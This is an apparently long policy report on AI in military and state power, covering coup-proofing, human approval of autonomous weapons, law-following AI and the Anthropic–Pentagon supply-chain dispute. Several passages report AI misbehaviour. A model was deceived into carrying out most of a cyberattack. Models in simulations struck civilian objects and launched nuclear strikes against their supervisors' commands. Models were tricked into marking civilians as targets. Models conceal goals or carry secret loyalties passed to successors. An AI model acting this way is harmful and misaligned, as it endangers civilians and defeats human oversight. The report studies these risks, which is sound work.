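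Buying weapons from several companies protects against someone secretly building them to obey an outsider, because one corrupted company would control only part of the force. This protection fails if all the companies use AI from the same developer, so Forethought wants several developers too. Using several companies would not stop a ruler whom all the weapons openly obeyed.

A ruler with enough power could abolish many of these rules. Forethought replies that some would be hard to remove without other people's consent. It also thinks many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even a removable rule might stop them.

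### Speed, rivals and control in advance

Military writers often object that people cannot approve decisions as fast as machines make them. A Modern War Institute article calls human override in real time "structurally fragile". Kulveit and colleagues add that a country which insists on human decisions may fall behind rivals that do not. Oktenli likewise argues that slowing autonomous weapons to human speed would give an advantage to an enemy that did not.

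These objections are strong for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, but much weaker for a decision to send a drone army into the country's own cities. Taking an hour to approve such a deployment gives a foreign rival little advantage. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, proposes adjusting autonomy to the mission, with deeper human involvement where the risk is high. The people who set a war's aims, areas and permitted targets usually have more time to decide than the operator watching the attack.

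Elise Annett and James Giordano would move human control earlier still. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they argue that final approval of a strike comes too late, because software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. They also argue that requiring approval at every step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI useful, so they would build the commander's intent into the software instead.

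Annett and Giordano's model treats a system's behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast components. The slow ones include the mission's aims and legal limits, and the fast ones are reactions to events on the battlefield. A weighting function strengthens or weakens each component as conditions change. It might preserve a rule about protected areas while giving the system more freedom to dodge enemy fire. They present no test of the model. If the model worked, software would be less likely to drift from what a commander wants, even when the commander wants something criminal.

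Oktenli wants a separate mechanism to decide whether an AI system has permission to act. He is responding partly to a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers falsely told an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into systems at roughly thirty organisations. Because deception can defeat a model's own safeguards, Oktenli would put the check outside the model, preferably anchored in hardware that the model cannot control.

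Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none came. It might gather sensor data or change position on its own, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's approval. This design makes quiet refusal possible again without relying on the AI's judgement about the law.

But the mechanism protects the commander's authority and does not necessarily protect the public from the commander. If one person can grant permission, a ruler needs only that person's cooperation. Armies could combine Oktenli's design with joint approval, so that the weapons stayed idle until several officials had each given permission. The hardware would then enforce a rule that otherwise depends on everyone following procedure.

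### Whether number, position or independence matters most

A person's place in the chain of command matters first, because a refusal has no effect if the ruler can go around the person who refuses. Missile crews are poorly placed to refuse, because others can launch without them and they do not know what the order is for. A person who approves the use of autonomous weapons would need to know the likely targets and effects, and the weapons would have to stay inactive unless that person consented.

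When every approver must consent to an order, their independence probably matters more than their number. Suppose three officials must all approve, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order because they have secure jobs, good information and time to think. They would stop the order 88 percent of the time, almost as often as fifty people who each have a 5 percent chance of refusing. If each person also mistakenly blocks 1 percent of lawful orders, the three would block about 3 percent of them, compared with 39 percent for the fifty.

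These numbers suggest that three well-protected approvers are a better safeguard than a long chain of obedient ones, assuming the three decide independently. A ruler can threaten, bribe or replace three people more easily than fifty, but adding an official who would agree anyway provides no further restraint.

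## How rulers fill the remaining posts with loyalists

A few well-protected approvers can restrain a ruler only if the ruler does not choose them. Rulers have long experience choosing loyal people, mostly from trying to prevent military coups. Coup-proofing means organizing and staffing armed forces and agencies so that they cannot overthrow the ruler. It mainly targets officers who might try to seize power rather than those who might refuse to fire on a crowd, but officers who owe their careers to the ruler are probably less likely to do either.

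### The tools of coup-proofing

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their rulers from coups. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power in a coup in November 1970 and was still president when Quinlivan wrote.

All three governments gave the most sensitive posts to people with family, tribal or religious ties to the ruler. Iraq's ruling party kept files on each member's tribe, and Saddam Hussein used them to put trusted associates in key positions and sideline those whose loyalty he doubted. He also married two of his daughters to important officials.

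Rulers have also built rival forces outside the regular army's chain of command. Such a force must be loyal, well armed and close enough to the capital to fight off a coup, but it need not be strong enough to win a civil war. Saudi Arabia recruited its National Guard from tribes that had backed the kingdom's founder, and stationed guard units between the capital and the regular army.

Several security agencies spied on the officers and on each other. Iraq relied on one agency until June 1973, when the agency's chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly carried out a coup. The government then created more agencies and kept reshuffling them. One had 5,000 staff, enough to place agents at every level of the armed forces. Rulers also moved individuals around. After the brother of Syria's President Asad, Rifaat, sent his own troops into Damascus in 1984, Asad sent a planeload of senior officers, including Rifaat,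 to Moscow until he called them back.

Finally, rulers paid for loyalty. Saudi Arabia and Iraq had oil money for salaries and subsidies, while Syria, which had less, let security officials profit from smuggling. Iraq's secret police had another reason to stay loyal, since they had taken part in so many abuses that they could not expect to survive a change of government.

These methods made armies worse at fighting foreign enemies. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Syria received several hundred modern T-62 tanks but gave them to trusted units held in reserve, so the divisions that led the attack did not have them. The trusted units later lost many of the tanks in desperate attempts to break through.

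### How well coup-proofing works

The best evidence on rival forces comes from the political scientist Erica De Bruin, who compiled data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) found that coups were less likely to succeed where rival forces existed, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's later book, a presidential guard may fight the plotters because it expects them to disband it.

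But rival forces did not reduce the number of coup attempts, and creating a new one raised the odds of an attempt the following year. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) suggests this is because the regular army resents the new force. Rulers may instead create new forces when they already expect a coup, and the data cannot rule this out. The odds rose after rulers set up militias and intelligence services, but there was no statistically significant increase after they set up presidential guards or militarised police. Rival forces also made it more likely that a coup attempt would turn into a civil war.

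*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that coup-proofing gives rulers more time but leaves the underlying risk high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that the best coup-proofing method depends on whether the plotters are elite officers or lower-ranking ones.

There is less evidence on whether coup-proofing prevents refusal. One example is Iraq in 1991, where parts of the regular army rebelled near Basra after the defeat in Kuwait, but Baghdad stayed quiet. At least two brigades of the Republican Guard, the main rival force to the regular army, were in the capital, and the police remained at their posts. Quinlivan attributes the quiet partly to these forces, but also to the regime's control of food and the number of residents who depended on the regime for jobs.

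### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow one. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In the usual account, rulers weaken the army to prevent coups, but accept the risk of a competent army when they face a dangerous enemy. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, point out that plotters who seize power also inherit the enemy, so a serious threat can make officers more loyal.

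Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, models a second kind of disloyalty, in which the army stands aside while an outside movement overthrows the government. The ruler chooses how far to favour competence over loyalty in the army, knowing that such a movement may arise. The army can then fight for the ruler, stage a coup, or stand aside. Competent armies often survive a change of government intact, so they have little reason to save the ruler.

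A ruler can be better off with a weaker army run by relatives than with a competent one, even if neither would ever attempt a coup. In a simplified example with invented numbers, officers keep everything if the ruler survives and lose everything if they fight and fail. A competent army has an 80 percent chance of defeating an uprising. But the next government will also need a competent army, so officers who stand aside can expect to keep 90 percent of what they have. They therefore stand aside, and the ruler falls. An army run by the ruler's relatives has only a 50 percent chance of winning, but its officers would keep perhaps 10 percent under a new government. They therefore fight, and the ruler has an even chance of surviving.

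The ruler's choice changes if the rebels are revolutionaries who would destroy any officer corps. Either army would then fight, so the ruler would want the more competent one. Paine concludes that rulers favour competence only in narrow circumstances like these.

### How automation could make loyalty cheaper

Coup-proofing has always been limited by the number of loyalists available to fill posts. Syria's Alawites, the religious group to which Asad belonged, made up 12 percent of the population. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have provided 13.7 people for every 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000 people, but holding down a population in conflict can take 20, more than the Alawites could supply. Saddam's home town could not fill all the posts when Iraq expanded the Republican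 Guard from one brigade to 28 during its war with Iran.

By Quinlivan's figures for Syria, a force of 20 per 1,000 people would need every man of military age from a group making up about 17.5 percent of the population. If machines cut the requirement to 1 per 1,000, a group of less than 1 percent would be enough. No government is known to have achieved such a reduction, but it would let a ruler rely on a very narrow base of support.

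A smaller staff is also easier to screen and watch. If any one member can independently veto an order, screening changes the chance of a veto as follows.

| | Each has a 5% chance of refusing | Each has a 1% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 approvers | 92% | 39% |
| 5 approvers | 23% | 5% |

Screening fifty people this well would still leave a substantial chance of a veto. Cutting the number to five and screening them almost eliminates that chance, and the smaller group makes thorough screening feasible.

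In a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Roff argued, much as Forethought does, that autonomous weapons could free dictators from having to satisfy their enforcers. A reader replied that remotely operated robots could bring the change earlier, because a few armed loyalists could supervise many unarmed operators in a central building and keep digital records of everything they did. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) adds that rulers historically extended the vote partly to persuade citizens to fight, a bargain that automated armies could make unnecessary. These are arguments about what might happen, not observations of a government that has done it.

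Automation might also let rulers appoint loyalists while losing less competence. A mediocre cousin of the president could command a capable force if software did the planning and drones did the fighting. In the example based on Paine's model, this might raise the loyal army's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, while its officers would still have no future under another government. The ruler would get a competent army without giving its commanders a reason to stand aside. The cousin would still need enough competence to notice when the software was wrong.

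### Technical posts since 2025

The United States government has recently been making it easier to fill technical posts with political allies. In February 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal staffing rules, recommended that agencies stop reserving chief information officer jobs for career officials. Nextgov's *Trump administration opens the door to politicize government tech executives* (2025) reported that political appointees could then take these jobs without the merit-based selection required of career staff. The next month the office recommended the same change for heads of personnel, according to Government Executive's *Trump administration moves to politicize top HR officials following firing at IRS* (2025).

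The administration argued that a chief information officer makes policy by deciding what to fund, Federal News Network (2025) reported. Elected governments often want their own people in jobs that shape policy. Gerald Connolly, then the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, saw the redesignation of these posts as an attempt to sideline career staff and asked the Office of Personnel Management to withdraw its memo, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Connolly Demands OPM Rescind the Redesignation of SES Chief Information* (2025).

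The change matters for refusal because the person who runs an agency's computer systems is well placed to learn of an improper request to search or combine its data. Career officials can still hold the redesignated posts, though. The memos show that loyalty could count for more in filling them, but they do not show that any appointee obeyed an order a predecessor would have refused.

In China, one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the Central Science and Technology Commission, which oversees the AI sector, according to *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026). The state has also promoted AI firms that follow Xi's priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire, a political scientist, suspects that this could create a new elite that depends on Xi for its success and could help him resist older party factions, but adds that nobody yet knows how far this has gone.

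### The leverage of those who remain

A ruler who depends on five people is more exposed to each of them than one who depends on five thousand. Any of the five can ask for more money or power in return for cooperating, and dismissing one may stop the system. Kzar's attempted coup shows the danger of giving one person a monopoly on security. Family ties did not remove that danger in Syria, where Asad's brother was the commander who confronted him in 1984.

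Rulers have traditionally guarded against coups by creating rival forces, but that adds posts and brings back some of the cost that automation saved. Automated rivals may also protect a ruler less well. De Bruin argues that rival forces defeat coups largely because their members have something to lose. Drones have no careers to protect, so a plotter who took over the software for two drone forces might meet no resistance from either.

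Rulers would also depend on engineers whose work they cannot judge. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) examines this problem in the US government's relations with private experts on autonomous weapons. Skilled outsiders produce better technology, but they are harder to control. They might do poor work, develop something the state does not want, or let a rival country have it. Strict rules and close supervision reduce those risks but make the experts less useful.

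Johansen and Kruck argue that rapid technological change pushes governments to leave experts alone, while rivalry with other powers pushes them to take charge. Over the past few decades, the United States moved from joint projects with companies to light regulation, then tried to build its own expertise, and later adopted stricter rules. Johansen and Kruck take these repeated reforms as a sign that no arrangement satisfied both needs for long.

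They expect the same trade-off in other advanced democracies with strong militaries. A dictator can threaten engineers in ways that a democracy cannot, but threats do not help a ruler tell a deliberate fault from an accidental one. Appointing a loyalist to supervise the engineers helps only if the loyalist understands the code. The best engineers would also be valuable to the next government so, much like Paine's competent officers, they could keep working until the ruler was in trouble and then stand aside.

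### Errors in predicting disloyalty

Rulers could try to use AI to identify disloyal people before they act. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *Journal of Democracy*) argues that such systems force a choice between two kinds of error. Flagging people on weak evidence leads rulers to punish many innocent people and provokes a backlash, while requiring strong evidence misses real opponents.

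A screening system's alarms are most often false when opponents are rare. Suppose one citizen in 10,000 is a threat and the system is 99 percent accurate. Among a million people, it will catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so roughly 99 percent of its alarms will be false.

Better accuracy would change this arithmetic, although Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can. A system that was right 99.99 percent of the time would flag only about 100 innocent people alongside the 100 threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian's other objections are stronger, because they give reasons to doubt that accuracy could rise so far. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials distort the data by hiding trouble when leaders demand stability and exaggerating it when leaders demand vigilance. Loyal staff who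 want to please the ruler may therefore make the system less reliable.

Screening officials is easier than screening a whole population. Suppose 1,000 people apply for technical posts, 50 of them would refuse an unlawful order, and a loyalty test is right 80 percent of the time. The test removes 40 of the 50 but also rejects 190 applicants who would have obeyed. Only 10 of the remaining 770 would refuse, so the share of refusers falls from 5 percent to 1.3 percent. A ruler with plenty of applicants could accept losing the 190, but the loss would matter much more if it included the few engineers who could keep the system running. The test may also mostly identify disloyal applicants who are bad at hiding their views.

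Surveillance of the public has a mixed record so far. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI helps governments recognise people they already suspect. During the pandemic, China gave citizens colour-coded health codes that controlled where they could go. In 2022 local officials in Henan reportedly turned angry bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. But protests against the pandemic restrictions still spread across the country that November, and the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks.

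Iran installed AI cameras to identify women who broke its dress code, yet many continued to defy it. The cameras also did not prevent the protests of January 2026, the country's largest since 1979. To suppress them, the government still needed men who were willing to shoot. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, it survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

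## Whether AI systems can refuse and report in place of people

A government that replaces soldiers and officials with software loses people who might have refused its orders. Designers could, in principle, make the software refuse. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents, especially those in government, should follow instructions only within the limits of the law. They call this law-following AI. Its opposite is an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever this helps its boss and is likely to go unpunished.

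In one hypothetical example, a president who is behind in the polls in 2032 secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the rival candidate. The agents take control of the candidate's self-driving campaign bus, killing everyone on board. A soldier would have had a legal duty to disobey that order, and a law-following agent would have refused it.

### How a law-following system would decide

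O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the core of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, which covers compensation for harm. They leave open which other laws an AI system should follow, and they do not insist that it obey every law perfectly. In earlier proposals for law-abiding machines, programmers usually translated a few rules into code. Current models can read the law, look up court decisions and consult a human lawyer in hard cases.

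When the law is unclear, an AI system could rely on its own reading, but it might then act on an eccentric conclusion. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the system to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to ignore improper ways of winning, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon. This method works poorly for the many rules that bind the executive but are rarely tested in court.

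An American president can also bind the executive branch to an interpretation of the law, usually through Justice Department lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to reject such an interpretation. This gap is serious because a government that wants to act unlawfully can first obtain an opinion that its plan is lawful. Australia's Department of Social Services obtained such an opinion about income averaging in 2017, and an AI system that followed it would have kept raising Robodebt's false debts.

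It is also unclear who would answer for a system's errors. Under the proposal, AI agents would have legal duties but no rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) says Spanish law may offer a precedent for this status. A court could order someone to disable an agent, alter it or confiscate its assets, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes many difficulties in designing such penalties. In practice the law would have to hold people responsible, such as those who develop, deploy or use the agent.

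O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under the relevant civil rights law, the state may be immune, and the agent deceived the medical staff.

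O'Keefe and colleagues would rather have AI agents tested before the government can use them in sensitive roles than have Congress let victims sue the government for what its agents do. They acknowledge that testing might slow the government's adoption of AI, and that current training methods cannot guarantee a law-abiding agent.

### Loyalty to one leader

Leaders may prefer AI systems that obey them over the law. In one scenario from Forethought, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but the president still replaces staff with loyal systems.

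An AI system that obeys the law could still be used for some abuses. In another Forethought scenario, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. The company's leaders could later tell it to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty, meaning a tendency to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, including some used by the armed forces. Researchers have already built experimental models that conceal their goals until they can act on them.

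Forethought wants developers to require their AI systems to follow the law and also to explicitly forbid them to help with coups. It says models that do AI research should refuse to insert secret loyalties into other AI systems or get around security. Under its proposals, auditors would examine the models, training data and code, and even senior executives could not access versions without safeguards unless they were authorised to.

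A plotter can still try something else after an AI system refuses to help. A more ambitious design would have the system report requests for help with a coup to an independent body, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, so that plotters would risk exposure just by asking.

False alarms would limit how widely a government could use such reporting, just as they limit attempts to screen a population for opponents. If AI agents handled a million government tasks a day and reported one in every thousand innocent tasks, investigators would receive about 1,000 false reports a day. Some innocent officials would come under suspicion, and investigators might stop reading the reports.

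An AI system required to report only requests for help with a coup would probably raise fewer false alarms than one required to report any wrongdoing. But officials planning how to resist a coup might ask the same questions as someone planning one, so a person should check each alert before it leads to an accusation. Before asking for help, a ruler could also cut the system's connection to the outside body that receives its reports. This would prevent an alert unless that body treated a loss of contact as a warning. The system would also have to act on what it noticed, and most agents in Kozachek and Srivastava's simulated public services did not do so.

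### The case for machines that refuse

Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion or a wish for revenge, and a machine has none of these motives. A drone has no life to protect, so it can wait to see whether a person is armed. It also has no family or career for a ruler to threaten. Only a third to a half of the American troops surveyed in 2025 said they would refuse a specific order such as shooting civilians, so a machine could be far from perfect and still refuse more often than they would.

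Another advantage of AI systems is that they can refuse more consistently than people. A plotter who needs three of an army's fifty drone groups might find three officers willing to help, but couldn't use any of the groups if all the drones ran on a model that always refused.

However, fear of punishment also helps deter human officials from breaking the law, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that AI agents do not have this fear. An AI agent therefore lacks some motives for committing a crime and one of the main motives for avoiding it, so its behaviour depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

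The refusals would also have to be extremely reliable. If a model refuses an unlawful order 99 percent of the time and its answers vary at random, someone who can ask 100 times without consequences has a 63 percent chance of getting it to comply at least once. A human officer would remember the earlier requests and might report them. To do the same, an AI system would need a record of past refusals that the person asking could not erase.

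### What developers have published

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, likens this to the conscientious objection that societies allow soldiers and doctors. The rule could cover cases that law-following AI would miss, because a leader can sometimes gain power illegitimately without clearly breaking a law.

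But Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models. It told TIME that models used by the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri takes this to mean that the constitution does not govern military versions. Anthropic's statement is less definite, but the public cannot tell from it what those versions would refuse.

OpenAI may also supply the military with models that refuse less. The Intercept (2026) reported that the company's Pentagon contract refers to "minimal refusal". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, said the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". The consumer version of ChatGPT, by contrast, declined to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

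Armies have an understandable reason to want fewer refusals. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that ordinary models refuse to answer many legitimate military questions when soldiers need accurate answers quickly. But a developer who removes refusals indiscriminately could also remove the few that would prevent a crime.

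*Testing the Limits* (2026), by the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey and a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that the limits AI companies announce set a low bar. These limits focus on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons, although the companies already help build software that selects and ranks targets. The companies also largely design their own safety tests, and the tests a model must pass before release do not cover compliance with international law.

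### How models behave in military tests

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), an independent study, ran 90 simulated crises set in three regions of the world. Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, made military decisions over several turns. All three attacked civilian objects, which violates the law of war, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models' tolerance for harm also grew as a crisis went on, with the average score for simulated civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

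The simulations used off-the-shelf models that are now out of date, and military versions might behave differently. The simulations also tested what the models chose to do, rather than whether they would refuse an unlawful order. But the differences between the models support Drinkall's conclusion that an army choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026) tested newer models in three exercises, in which they marked targets in drone images, surveyed a simulated battlefield and marked targets in real satellite images. The study covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

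Models from different developers behaved very differently. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target 71 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 6 percent of the time. Neither figure measures legal judgement, because some targets would be lawful and a model that refuses nearly everything does not distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

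In the drone exercises, models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers. Most continued the battlefield survey after being shown images of the casualties that had followed their reports. When a model refused, the researchers could usually get it to comply by misleading it about the task.

Vals AI did not measure the models' accuracy, their compliance with the law of war or their performance in real military work. It also did not ask them to make the final decision to strike, which they typically refuse to make. That refusal may have little effect if the same model will supply the target to a person or program that makes the decision.

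Models can also disobey when they should obey, as when they launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands in simulations. Fujimoto and Benz report that better reasoning did not reduce the danger across the 12 models tested. An army therefore cannot assume that a smarter model will be better at choosing when to refuse.

### What a model can know

Even a model that interpreted the law perfectly would need the facts to apply it. Many models in the Vals AI study marked the school at Minab when given satellite images of the area. A model given only images of roofs and walls may not detect children inside, and the sailors who fired the missile probably did not know they were there either.

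People often rely on important information from outside official channels. Ronald Ridenhour heard about My Lai from friends, and Stanislav Petrov doubted a missile warning because of what he believed about American strategy. An AI system depends far more on the information its operator provides. The operator could lie to it or divide an unlawful operation into tasks that look harmless, as a commander might split up orders to avoid joint approval.

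An AI agent with access to several agencies' records could have more information than any single official, although the government would decide which records the agent could read. For example, the agent might find that a list of supposed tax cheats matched a list of people who had attended a protest.

### Who controls the refusals

An AI system that refuses an unlawful order does little good if the ruler can retrain it, replace it with a more obedient model or give the task to a person. Replacing a model may look like a routine software update, while removing an officer who refuses can provoke colleagues or create a witness with a grievance.

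Copies of one model are also poor substitutes for independent people. If fifty officials each have an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, at least one probably will. If fifty copies of a model all respond the same way, the chance that any of them refuses is still 5 percent.

The developer shapes that decision in advance for every copy. Anthropic's constitution puts the company's instructions above those of its customers, and Abiri objects that no democratic body approved this arrangement. In 2023 Anthropic helped run an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for training a model. Only about half of their version overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on their version showed less bias on nine social measures and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri notes that the 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment, and argues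 that public institutions should set the rules.

Courts could also become a single point of control. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that one district judge might be able to change how every law-following system in the country interpreted a law. They suggest giving such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Refusals would be more independent if models from several developers had to approve an order, but not if the government could choose just one of those models, because it could pick whichever complied most often.

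O'Keefe and colleagues also propose chips that would run only AI agents certified as law-following, and government AI agents that would refuse to deal with uncertified ones. These measures could make it harder for a ruler to switch to an agent that would break the law on his orders, but only if someone other than the ruler controlled certification.

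## When the company that supplies the system refuses

A government that buys its AI depends on the companies that make it, and only a few companies make the most capable models. One company's refusal could therefore affect work that thousands of soldiers and officials once did, any of whom might have objected.

A supplier can refuse by writing limits into the contract, although these may be hard to enforce if it cannot see what the customer does. It can also build limits into the product. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then worked to make the model usable for the agency. A supplier can also withdraw the service, which is easy if the software runs on its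 own computers and much harder once the customer has a copy. Employees can refuse to do the work too, which may push their managers into one of the other steps.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

Google's employees made the best-known protest of this kind. In 2017 the company began helping Project Maven, then a Pentagon effort to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 The New York Times published a letter in which more than 3,000 employees said that Google "should not be in the business of war". Gizmodo reported that about a dozen people resigned. That June, Google said it would let the contract expire the following year and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

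The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir. Staff had won the pledge, but management could withdraw it without their consent. Google did so in February 2025, arguing that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. That December, its Gemini model became the first on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform.

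### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence of the Israeli military using its technology to harm people in Gaza, though it admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

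After the August report, Microsoft ordered a new review. Its president, Brad Smith, announced on 25 September that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The reviewers relied on the company's own business records and did not read the customer's data, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The records supported parts of the newspaper's account, including the use of storage in the Netherlands.

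Microsoft already had those records, but it didn't look for this use until a news report prompted it to. The journalists had drawn on leaked company documents and on sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, so the company's refusal depended on whistleblowing. The refusal also came late, because the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the August article, according to the Guardian.

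### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic set its limits on military use in advance. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to do work such as analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

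These limits were only written terms. According to the court order, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down once it was running on military systems.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

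The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But a promise to obey the law would not have satisfied Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American policy also permits weapons that attack without a person approving each target, and Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable for such weapons.

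### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By the company's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

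On 26 February Amodei publicly declined, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter was dated 3 March. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never before designated an American company this way. One of the two laws it used defines a supply chain risk as the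 danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and he accused the company of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. Another complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

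The negotiations continued even then. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures that month and ruled for the company on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access models already in use, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

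The government's lawyers had described the designation as much narrower than the one Hegseth had announced. They told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on the second law, decided two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

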